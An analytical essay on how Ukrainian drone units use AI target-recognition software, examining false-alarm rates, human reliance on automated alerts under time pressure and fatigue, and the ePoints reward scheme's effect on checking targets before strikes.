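Suppose the software examines 1,000 scenes, 20 of which contain a Russian vehicle. It finds 14 of the vehicles and misses 6. If it also flags 5 percent of the 980 empty scenes, it produces 49 false flags. The analyst sees 63 flags, and only 14 of them, or 22 percent, are right. If the software still misses 6 vehicles but flags only 0.5 percent of the empty scenes, it produces about 5 false flags, and 74 percent of all flags are right.

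In general, the share of correct flags is

b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of scenes that contain a vehicle, h is the share of those vehicles that the software finds, and f is the share of empty scenes that it flags. The ministry has published a value for h only. An analyst whose flags are mostly right and one whose flags are mostly wrong could both be using software that finds 70 percent of equipment.

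The formula also shows why it matters what the company head meant by 5 percent. He may have meant that 5 percent of the model's flags were wrong, at least in training, or that the model flagged 5 percent of empty images. In the second case, the model could still do well in a test and badly at the front. UNIAN says that developers start with thousands or tens of thousands of images of the target they want the weapon to hit. If a model found 70 percent of tanks and flagged 5 percent of empty images, 93 percent of its flags would be right in a test where half the images contained a tank. Over quiet fields where one scene in fifty contains a tank, only 22 percent would be right.

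The share of flags that are right also varies along the front. On a busy supply road where 200 scenes in 1,000 contain a vehicle, the software would find 140 of them and falsely flag 40 of the 800 empty scenes (5 percent), so 78 percent of its flags would be right. A crew watching that road and a crew watching an empty wood could truthfully give opposite accounts of the same software.

### Moving the threshold

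The number of extra vehicles the software misses when developers raise the threshold depends on how well it separates vehicles from empty ground. The table below uses the standard model from signal detection theory. The software gives every scene a score, and scenes with vehicles score higher on average than scenes without them. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of about 2.2 fits the case with 14 vehicles found and 49 false flags, and the other rows show how the same software would perform at other thresholds.

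| Threshold | Vehicles found, of 20 | Vehicles missed | False flags, from 980 empty scenes | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 3 | 147 | 10% |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| High | 7 | 13 | 5 | 58% |

No row has both 14 vehicles found and 5 false flags. Developers would need better software, with a d′ of about 3.1, to achieve both. A company that says it has cut false alarms by nine-tenths may therefore have improved its model a lot, or may have moved the threshold and lost half the vehicles it used to find. Readers would need a figure for missed vehicles to know which happened.

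When the threshold is lowered from middle to low, the system detects 3 more vehicles and raises 98 more false flags, or about 33 for each extra vehicle. At ten seconds per flag, an analyst would spend about five and a half minutes checking false flags for each extra vehicle. That would be worth it on a quiet night if the vehicle turned out to be a rocket launcher, but probably not during an assault.

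False alerts are more dangerous when nobody checks the target before the strike. UNIAN describes weapons on which a soldier picks "tanks" from a menu and launches the drone, which then searches for a target by itself. A false alert on such a weapon could waste the drone or kill somebody, rather than waste ten seconds, so a threshold that suits a command post would be too dangerous. The ministry hasn't said whether an analyst can change the threshold.

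### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alert system. Compliance is acting when an alert comes, as when a duty officer opens a feed because a frame flashed on it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alert as a true sign that nothing is there, as when the officer ignores a feed because it has no frame.

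If people responded only to the odds, compliance would depend on how often flags are right, and reliance on how often unflagged scenes are empty. In the example with 49 false flags, the software leaves 937 scenes unflagged, and 931 of them (99.4 percent) are empty. An officer who stops looking at unflagged video will miss 30 percent of the vehicles, but will almost never see evidence that this was a mistake.

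Experiments suggest that false alarms affect both behaviours. In the technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students did a tracking task while a diagnostic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

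*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found a similar asymmetry in a task closer to searching drone video. The accuracy of the alerts affected how people responded to both alerts and silence, but the accuracy of silence didn't affect how they responded to alerts. This makes sense if people form one general opinion of the tool, mostly from the errors they can see. An analyst who has dismissed ten alerts for puddles may conclude that the software is bad and start searching the unflagged feeds too. That would be tiring, but the analyst might find a vehicle the software had missed.

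In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and two colleagues tested something closer to a drone crew's work. Participants flew a simulated drone and searched the ground while an aid monitored the aircraft's condition. For some participants the aid was always right. For others it was right 60 percent of the time, and its errors were either mainly false alerts or mainly misses. The results were consistent with the division between compliance and reliance. But the alerts concerned faults in the drone, and a pilot can check a gauge more easily than a possible target under a tree.

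Other experiments found false alarms less harmful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an alert system helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. They complied with alerts less as false alerts increased, but their tracking improved, and the researchers concluded that designers had good reason to accept several false alarms for each miss. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes similarly mixed results from driving simulators. Some studies found that drivers obeyed warnings less as false alarms increased, and others found little change. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had stopped listening to the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

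False alarms seem to reduce people's willingness to respond more than misses do, but they aren't always worse, because the harm from a miss depends on what was missed. The student pilots could also look for the other aircraft themselves on a traffic display. An analyst with thirty feeds is less likely to catch a target the system missed, which is an argument for Ukrainian developers to tolerate more false alarms.

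### The 70 percent that isn't the ministry's

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 earlier studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that aids less than about 70 percent reliable left people worse off than having no aid. This threshold does not show that Avengers is barely worth having, because the ministry's 70 percent figure measures something different.

Reliability in these studies is roughly the share of the aid's judgments that are correct, counting silences as well as alerts. In the example with 49 false flags, the software correctly flags 14 scenes and correctly leaves 931 alone, so it is 94.5 percent reliable even though it misses six vehicles and most of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be 98 percent reliable. The measure works reasonably well in a laboratory where faults are fairly common, but it would overstate the performance of almost any software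 that watches mostly empty fields. The ministry has not published enough to show whether Avengers falls above or below Wickens and Dixon's line.

A poor aid can make people perform worse, even though they could ignore it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites Wickens and Dixon's image of a "concrete life preserver", which people in deep water hold on to although they would do better without it. According to the paper, people who find a task hard may rely on the aid more, but the aid also makes more errors on hard tasks, and people who notice those errors may rely on it less.

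In the woods in winter, an analyst who can make out nothing on a thermal image may accept the software's box because there is nothing else to go on. An hour later, after the software has labelled three bushes as vehicles, the same analyst may dismiss a box around a real vehicle. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies of alarm systems find people rely on them too little, so much so that the person and the alarm together tell signals from noise less well than the alarm would alone. This tempers the worry about automation bias, but a system that does better than a student in a laboratory may not do better than an analyst who has watched the same tree line for months.

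### Crying wolf

In its strong form, the "cry wolf" effect means that people exposed to many false alarms ignore true ones or respond to them late. A 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues tested for this effect using 495 real alerts from American air traffic control centres, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. Nearly half of the alerts were false.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres reacted more slowly. Controllers had often seen the conflict developing on their own displays and dealt with it before the alert sounded, and they treated the alert as a backup.

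This is encouraging because it shows that a high false-alarm rate doesn't have to lead to ignored alerts among professionals whose mistakes could kill people. But a Ukrainian command post differs in the way that probably mattered most. A controller is already following both aircraft and can usually tell at once whether an alert makes sense, while a duty officer with thirty feeds often learns there is something to look at only because a frame appears. The officer has no earlier judgment to fall back on, so a long run of false flags could do more harm.

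The controllers' experience would apply better to a reconnaissance crew that has flown over the same fields for weeks. If the crew already knows about a wreck by a bridge, it can quickly dismiss an alert there and still take an unfamiliar one seriously.

### Does the software reduce fatigue?

In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that Avengers lets operators decide faster and reduces the risk of errors caused by fatigue. CSIS similarly says that automatic recognition eases the burden on frontline personnel. Neither compares the errors tired analysts make with and without the software.

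The claim has a sound basis, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Later researchers have found similar declines in many kinds of monitoring. Software processes the last hour of a night's video the same way as the first.

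It also gives the analyst the new task of dismissing false flags. Even with 49 of them, this could be much less work than searching. At ten seconds each, checking the 63 flags in the example takes about ten minutes, while checking all 1,000 scenes takes nearly three hours. The ministry's claim is quite plausible for an analyst who looks only at flags.

But ten seconds may not be enough for the difficult cases. UNIAN's article opens with a wood where a person may see nothing special among the black trunks, shadows and snow, while the software draws a red rectangle around a tiny figure trying to hide. The software helps most in cases like this, but these flags are also the hardest to dismiss, because an analyst who sees only trunks can't tell whether the software has found a hidden man or made a mistake. The drone may have to fly back for another look, and a few such cases an hour could take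 more effort than dozens of flagged puddles.

The saving also disappears if commanders want the missed vehicles found, because someone then has to search the unflagged video. This is more tedious than searching all the video, since only 6 of the 937 unflagged scenes contain a vehicle (about one in 156), compared with 20 of the original 1,000. Those 6 are probably the hardest to see, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people watching an automated system caught fewer failures than people who did the whole task by hand, even when the system was unreliable.

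Wrong flags can also cause misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching breast scans missed far fewer cancers when a computer-drawn mark was in the right place, but relied on the mark too much when the cancer was elsewhere. A flag on a burnt-out truck might similarly draw an analyst's attention away from a gun under trees fifty metres away. The software probably reduces fatigue-related errors for the vehicles it flags, but it may increase them for those it misses, which the ministry's figures suggest are three in ten.

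No published account seems to measure alert fatigue in a Ukrainian unit. When a frame flashed red in the bunker that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the troops responded at once, but that was one alert with reporters in the room. Volkov's complaints show that his operators deal with false flags, but don't show that they have started to respond more slowly. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that exhausted analysts may start to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. It says this has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza, but cites no case from Ukraine.

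Too many alerts can cause both alert fatigue, in which an analyst leaves a flashing frame unopened, and rubber-stamping, in which the analyst opens it and clicks "accept" without checking it. If Vezha records when each flag appears and when someone responds, the ministry could look for fatigue by checking whether responses slow down late in a shift or after many false flags.

### Designing better alerts

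The Cipher Brief recommends sorting alerts into tiers, merging duplicates automatically, showing confidence scores and limiting how many "priority" alerts one person can receive in a given period. It offers no test of these measures on drone video.

Graded alerts show how likely or urgent a target is, not only whether the software has found something. In a 1988 experiment, Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that alarms that signalled likelihood by colour or voice could help people divide their attention between two tasks. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system with three levels of alert did no better than one with two. The orange frames in the First Separate Assault Regiment's command post are a kind of grading, though they express doubt about which army a vehicle belongs to, not about whether there is a vehicle. That seems sensible, because the officer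 then knows what to check.

The case for merging duplicate alerts is stronger. If a parked truck appears in four drones' video, an analyst could get four flags for it, and forty by morning. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that doctors became less likely to accept a reminder from their clinic's software as they received more reminders per visit and as more of those reminders were repeats. Delta already keeps a history for each object on the map, so the software could attach a new flag to the object's existing record instead of raising another alert.

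Merging can also cause missed targets. If a second truck parks where the first one stood, the software may add it to the first truck's record and send no alert. If someone has dismissed a false alarm, the software could also send no alert for a real vehicle that arrives later in the same spot. Cautiously designed software would raise a new alert when an object moves, changes shape or reappears after an absence.

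The simulated shooting task gives some support for showing confidence scores, as long as developers keep them calibrated. Expressing confidence in words may have less effect than showing a number. *The message matters*, another study of cancer search, found no significant overall difference in how many cancers people missed between messages that used "present" and those that used "likely".

In the same experiments, people missed more cancers when the computer recommended no further examination than when it recommended one. A Vezha screen that labelled feeds without alerts "no targets" would probably lead operators to miss targets in the same way. Leaving those feeds unlabelled is safer, and a note such as "not checked for infantry" would be better still where it is true.

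Unlike the cadet experiment, the breast-scan study also provides evidence on judging first. People who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks immediately. They missed 21 percent, compared with 32 percent for people in a separate experiment who could choose whether to call up the marks, and they raised no more false alarms. Judging first would suit analysts who recheck recorded footage one video at a time, but not an officer with thirty live feeds, who can't search any of them properly before a flag appears.

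Capping alerts per person is the most direct way to prevent overload, but also the riskiest. If the software shows only the highest-scoring flags, the cap works like a higher threshold. In the example, the software found 14 of the 20 vehicles, but an analyst limited to the 12 highest-scoring flags would see only 7 of them. The cap would hide the most vehicles during an assault, when there are the most to find. Passing the extra flags to a second analyst avoids this, if the command post has one available.

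## Time pressure, exhaustion and incentives

An officer needs time to compare an alert with a map or ask another crew about it, but Ukraine has worked hard to strike targets sooner after finding them. The chief of staff of one battalion in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit reporting an enemy position and the first artillery rounds. It now takes three to five minutes.

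Most of the quarter of an hour saved probably came from faster communication rather than less checking. Both figures are measured from when the unit reports the position, so neither includes the time the crew spent looking at the target beforehand. Honchar says drone intelligence used to reach the artillery through a chain of radio calls. At each step someone presumably had to write down the coordinates and repeat them. With Delta, everyone nearby sees the marker at once. The gunners still have to aim and load, which probably takes up much of the remaining time.

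Some of the old delay may have unintentionally served as a check. Anyone relaying a report could object that a Ukrainian patrol was at that location, and a marker that goes straight to the gunners passes fewer people who might know. But each relay could also garble a coordinate, and a longer delay made the coordinates more out of date. Soldiers walking at 5 kilometres an hour cover about 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, compared with 250 to 420 metres in three to five minutes.

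The chief of staff was giving rough figures for artillery, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the interval. Guillaume Ptak of The Washington Times describes a much faster process, in which software tags targets, people verify them and the targets reach the artillery within seconds. If those seconds include the verification, it can't be much more than a glance, but they may cover only the transmission.

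### Short views and failing links

CEPA reports that Volkov's crews in the Kharkiv sector often see a target only when it is within reach. Russian air defences around Belgorod keep his reconnaissance aircraft from flying far across the border, so the crews can't follow a truck from its depot. Closer to the front, Russian infantry move in groups of two or three through forest and tunnels, and many soldiers ride motorcycles. A motorcycle at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a 200-metre gap between two woods in 12 seconds. If an analyst spends those seconds asking a colleague for an opinion, the colleague may only be able to see the target on the recording.

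An attack pilot has a different problem. The image of the target gets clearer as the drone approaches, but the pilot has less time left to act on it. The table assumes a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour toward a truck 2.5 metres wide and high, with a camera that has a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. The fourth column uses a rule of thumb that the US Army researcher John Johnson published in 1958. His observers had about a 50% chance of detecting an object when its smaller dimension spanned roughly two pixels (in today's terms), of recognising its type at eight, and of identifying the model at thirteen.

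| Distance | Time to impact | Size of truck in image | What the pilot can tell, at about even odds | Can the pilot still turn away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 29 s | 2 pixels | Something is there | Yes, if the link holds |
| 300 m | 11 s | 5 pixels | Little more than that | Yes, if the link holds |
| 200 m | 7 s | 8 pixels | It is a truck and not a tank | Yes, if the link holds |
| 125 m | 4.5 s | 13 pixels | Which model of truck | Only if the pilot decides within about two seconds |
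| 50 m | 1.8 s | 32 pixels | Damage, perhaps markings or people | Probably not |

The last column assumes that a pilot needs about 2.5 seconds to react and steer clear. Under these assumptions, the pilot has less than five seconds between recognising a truck and losing the chance to spare it. Johnson's levels don't cover whose truck it is. A zoom lens would let the pilot reach each level earlier, and a noisy analogue picture would cause a delay.

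Jamming can force a pilot to decide earlier. If the pilot expects to lose the link 300 metres from a truck, they have to decide while it is about five pixels wide. Once the link is lost, a drone that has locked onto the target may well hit it, while one that can't lock will probably miss. Pilots whose drones can lock therefore have a good reason to commit early, on a worse picture. CEPA says that automatic target cues can speed up a crew's decisions, especially when the link is poor, so crews may rely on the software most when its alerts are hardest to check.

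A radio link can also fail without jamming, because a drone descending toward its target may drop behind a hill or trees that block the signal. Fibre-optic drones largely avoid both problems, but to use the clearest picture, their pilots still have to decide in the last few seconds shown in the table.

### How hurried people use machine advice

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

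Some simple arithmetic shows how both results can follow from the same behaviour. Suppose a person follows the aid in a share c of cases and otherwise uses their own judgment. Their accuracy is

c × r + (1 − c) × q,

where r is the aid's accuracy and q is the person's own. Hurry raises c and lowers q. Say that an unhurried person follows the aid half the time and is right 85 percent of the time alone, while a hurried person follows it 90 percent of the time and is right 75 percent of the time alone. With an aid that is 95 percent accurate, hurry raises overall accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. With one that is 70 percent accurate, hurry lowers it from about 78 to 71 percent. (These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that people are no more likely to follow good advice than bad.)

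Haste doesn't always make a command post less accurate. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which participants with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried participants followed it and did at least as well as the aid. In the paper's own experiment, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. A hurried analyst might do well to accept a flag on a well-hidden howitzer if such flags are nearly always right, but Avengers has no published false-alarm rate, so there is no way to know whether they are.

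Habits formed under time pressure can also persist after the pressure eases. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports an experiment in which 72 students used an aid that was 95 percent reliable. Those who had to work fast in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. This did them no harm because the aid was reliable. But an officer who learns to accept every flag during an assault may keep doing so on a quiet night, when there is time to check and a smaller share of flags is probably correct.

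*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its help improved their accuracy at all three viewing times, especially the shorter ones, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate at every viewing time.

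Participants couldn't look again once they had the advice, just as an analyst can't look again at a soldier who has run into the trees. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether hurry makes people accept more wrong answers, because each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. An earlier version with another set of faces found no statistically significant effect of time pressure on reliance. The researchers suspect that those faces were too easy, which would fit Tunstall and Rice's result.

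Haste also changes which errors people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Those with 10 seconds per bag were right 90.4 percent of the time, and those with 5 seconds were right 83.7 percent of the time. The hurried group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, and its false alarm rate was 4 points higher. When a bag contained no weapon, the hurried group also uncovered less of the image before deciding. If drone analysts respond similarly, haste would mainly make them miss more unflagged vehicles.

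The novices in that experiment were 88.3 percent accurate on their own but 86.3 percent accurate with the aid, which was 85 percent reliable. A recognition tool could help a Ukrainian analyst at night, when targets are harder to see, but make the same analyst less accurate in clear daylight.

Explaining the software's advice doesn't seem to solve the problem of haste. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing more of the reasoning helped in general but didn't remove the harm from time pressure, perhaps because reading it also takes time.

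Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7 percent of cases. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the advice. A drone officer's decision is often yes or no, so the size of an error is harder to define. A larger error might be mistaking a civilian van for a rocket launcher rather than for an army truck.

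The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure* (2009), found that people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when hurried, but found no significant change in how they approached the problem. Another experiment, cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), found that people given more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. This is plausible because reconsidering takes time, so a pilot with two seconds might ignore a correct warning.

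That work also cites a comparison that complicates the proposal to have officers judge an image before they see the software's label. Hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. Asking for an independent judgment first could therefore add seconds in an urgent case for little benefit, although average results may not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

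Only one of these experiments put soldiers in the role of drone operators deciding whether to attack. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who had 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. Participants chose to attack in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent where it clearly wasn't, and 60 percent where they had to weigh a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report no significant effect of time pressure or AI advice on these rates.

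The participants' sense of responsibility did change. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it fell from 73 to 71 under time pressure. The researchers read too much into the second drop when they take it as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance. A soldier can feel slightly less responsible and still reject bad advice, and the paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong recommendations. With only 36 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on attacks.

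### Tired and endangered crews

Half-crushed energy drink cans littered the floor of the bunker that Méheut and Konovalova visited. The cans suggest long shifts, but they don't show how long anyone had been awake or whether tired officers check flags less.

Attack crews also do physical work and face danger. Yevhen, a pilot in Volkov's unit, told CEPA that crews walk five to seven kilometres to their positions, sometimes carrying equipment, because Russian drones target the vehicles. Viacheslav Shutenko, who commands the 44th Brigade's drone battalion, says in RBC-Ukraine's *'We lack manpower to hold every meter of the front'* that his pilots have worked 500 to 800 metres from Russian troops and once as close as 300. Pilots that close have reasons unrelated to the target to finish quickly.

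Shutenko also says that drone units, like the infantry, are short of people. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units in general are at 50 to 60 percent of authorised strength, and that one unnamed brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. If a command post has half the analysts it should, each one watches about twice as many feeds or works twice as long. There may be nobody free to give a second opinion, even when the target isn't moving.

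Losses also remove the people best able to reject a bad alert. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. A replacement pilot hasn't yet learned what a wet wheel rut looks like from the air, and may reasonably conclude that the software is more reliable than they are.

No published study seems to have measured sleep, stress or workload in Ukrainian drone operators, let alone linked any of these to how they handle flags. Research on other countries' crews is a poor substitute. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, on Israeli operators, assumes that they face no direct threat during missions, which is untrue of a pilot 500 metres from Russian infantry. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, cites preliminary evidence that operators who select and strike targets score higher on the Maslach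 Burnout Inventory, a standard burnout questionnaire, than those who only watch. If this holds in Ukraine, attack pilots may be more worn down than reconnaissance crews, but burnout scores don't show who accepts more false flags.

*Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, a study from China, cites research in which 46 to 48 percent of Reaper and Global Hawk pilots had severe symptoms such as inattention, anxiety and poor sleep. This figure needs care because it matches the share of crew members who described high operational stress, a milder finding, in a US Air Force survey reported in 2011. Those crews also mostly worked from bases far from the fighting.

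General sleep research is probably a better guide. In 2000, Ann-Maree Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer published an experiment with 39 people, most of them transport workers and the rest from the army. After 17 to 19 hours awake, they did as badly on some tests of speed and accuracy as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. An officer at the end of a night shift could easily be in that state. The experiment doesn't show whether such an officer would accept more flags or overlook more of them. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that stressed people fall back on intuition, which could lead a tired officer either to accept a flag or to dismiss it as a false alarm.

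Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) to use Ukrainian footage and analysts who have just finished a real shift. In the original, 131 people carried out surveillance with several simulated drones, and the study examined how time on task and the automation's reliability affected their accuracy and their dependence on the automation. The adapted experiment would be far more informative than another survey of stress.

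### Points for confirmed hits

Ukrainian drone units also have a material reason to strike often. Under a government scheme called ePoints, a unit earns points for each confirmed hit and exchanges them for drones and other equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says about 95 percent of drone units have joined, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment*. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports more than 400 units.

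The full list of point values is classified, but officials have disclosed parts of it. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that an infantryman is worth 12 points, a figure Fedorov gave in 2025. Ptak gives older values of 6 points for a soldier and 40 for a destroyed tank. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* dates a doubling of points for personnel to September 2025, which matches the increase from 6 to 12. Since April 2026, a Russian drone operator has been worth twice as much as an infantryman, or 24 points if the base value hasn't changed. On 4 December 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones.

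A unit earns no points for hitting a false target such as a puddle, so checking flags first can raise its score if it is short of drones, but can lower it if it is short of targets. Suppose that 60 percent of a unit's "soldier" flags are right, that half its attacks on real targets succeed, and that each success earns 12 points. With ten drones and more flags than it can attack, the unit earns an average of 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 12 = 36 points if it attacks without checking. If checking raises the share of real targets to 90 percent, the same ten drones earn 54. If the unit instead has plenty of drones but only ten flags, and 40 percent of the real targets escape while someone checks, attacking all ten earns 36 points and checking first earns about 22.

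Units therefore have reason to take more care when drones are scarce and to act faster when targets are. The scheme shifts this balance, since a successful unit can buy more drones and may then worry less about wasting one. The first buyer, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, received its order in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

Competition between crews also favours speed. *Exchange of e-points for drones* links to a video in which two pilots from Dovbush's Hornets, a unit of the 68th Jäger Brigade, race each other to attack. The unit published the video itself, so the race may be partly for show. But the ministry publishes rankings of units by points, and if only the first crew to hit a target gets credit, a crew that stops to check could lose points to another crew nearby.

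Video verification happens after the strike, so it can't save anyone the crew hit by mistake. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. These can prove that a drone killed a man without showing whether the pilot could or should have turned away. The newspaper describes a pair that the Spartan Brigade submitted in April 2026. In the first, a Russian soldier sees the drone only when it is almost on him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The second shows his body. The newspaper doesn't say whether he was trying to surrender, and a man might raise his hands in panic without meaning to surrender. It also doesn't say whether the officials who check the videos consider that question.

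Reviewers could still discourage careless strikes by rejecting doubtful targets and reporting them to commanders. Public descriptions of the points scheme mention points for successes but no deductions for hitting a civilian car or a Ukrainian vehicle. Military law may deal with those cases separately. According to Ptak, analysts worry that the points could weaken restraint. Researchers at the Lieber Institute say the scheme must not replace command oversight and legal review.

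The demand for video probably also helps crews check targets. A unit that wants credit for a hit has a reason to keep a reconnaissance drone overhead to film it, and the drone's crew can look at the target before the attack as well as after. The scheme also awards points for some reconnaissance missions, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*. Extra points for a documented second look before the strike would create a much more direct incentive to check.

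Bigger rewards may not be enough, though. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with more to lose took longer over their decisions but, if anything, tended to accept more of the AI's wrong advice. This was only a trend in a laboratory task, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that commanders shouldn't judge how well pilots check alerts by how long they spend on them.

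### Which strikes leave time for a check

The drone's flight is the most obvious opportunity for further checks. Volkov's unit mostly attacks targets 20 to 30 kilometres behind the front, which a drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 to 18 minutes to reach. Unlike a shell, the drone can turn back if the link holds, so an officer can launch it at once and use the flight to ask another crew for its opinion or look up the vehicle's history on Delta. This works only if someone is still willing to call off the strike, which may be harder than not launching in the first place.

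The times below are estimates for a drone at that speed, and they assume that someone is available to make the check.

| Type of strike | Time for a check | A realistic independent check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked gun, radar or dugout | Hours, sometimes days | A second flight from another angle, or earlier pictures on Delta | Camouflage; too few crews |
| Truck 20–30 km away, watched by a reconnaissance drone | 12–18 minutes of flight | The reconnaissance crew's own view, and a second analyst | Losing sight of the truck or the link |
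| Infantry 5 km away, watched by a reconnaissance drone | About 3 minutes of flight | A map of friendly positions, and a call to the nearest unit | Trees; out-of-date positions |
| Several groups during an assault | Perhaps seconds for each | Friendly positions checked in advance for the whole area | Too many flags for the people on duty |
| A target that the attack drone finds for itself | Seconds | Almost none, unless the drone can circle or another is watching | The approach itself |

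A reconnaissance drone overhead helps most with checking moving targets, because the attack pilot no longer has the only view. A camera with seven-times zoom shows a truck at 1,400 metres in as much detail as the attack camera in the timeline shows at 200 metres, and the drone carrying it doesn't have to fly into the target. With this second view, a crew could reasonably check most strikes on logistics and many strikes on infantry without losing the target.

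Faster data sharing can also help. If Delta saves 15 minutes of radio calls, a commander could use one of them to have a colleague who hasn't seen the software's label check the target. That delay makes almost no difference when the target is a howitzer that hasn't moved since yesterday. During an assault it may mean losing a trench, and a commander would be right to rely on rules agreed beforehand, such as a line beyond which no Ukrainian soldiers should be.

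Hunting drones leave crews the least time to check a target. A crew that sends one along a road without another drone watching has to do nearly all its checking before launch, by establishing who uses the road and at what hours. If the crew can't establish that, the few seconds after a box appears are too short to make up for the missing checks.

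## How often flags are checked before strikes

A brief search in English and Ukrainian found no published figure for how often Ukrainian units check flags before a strike, or how often they approve or override them. A longer search might find one, and the armed forces may well have unpublished figures.

The published figures don't show how often people check flags before strikes. The ministry's figures of 70 percent and 2.2 seconds describe the software. UNN reports that the ministry also claims AI saves analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend finding signs of the enemy in photos and video, but the ministry doesn't say whether command posts use that time to check flags or to watch more feeds. CSIS puts the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 percent, up from 10 to 20, but that rate measures whether drones engage their targets, not whether anyone checked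 the targets first. An arms-industry association told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that most combat systems leave the decision to open fire to a commander or operator, but this doesn't show how carefully that person makes the decision.

### Four meanings of "checked"

At a minimum, "checked" can mean that someone clicked to accept the flag without really looking at the picture. This catches almost no mistakes, except perhaps a flag in a village that the person knows Ukrainian troops hold.

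A check can also mean looking at the flagged image to decide whether the label is correct. This should catch many puddles mistaken for targets. It helps less with a grey smudge on a thermal camera, where the label may determine what the person sees.

A more demanding check is to compare the flag with a second source, such as another drone's camera, a map of friendly positions or the object's history on Delta. This can show that the object is a Ukrainian truck or an already destroyed vehicle, either of which may look just like a valid target in the image.

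Finally, someone can judge the object without seeing the flag. This removes the label's influence but not other sources of error. A colleague who sees a burnt-out truck from the same angle, without a box around it, may still mistake it for a working one. So a blind judgment isn't always better than calling the crew that watched the truck burn.

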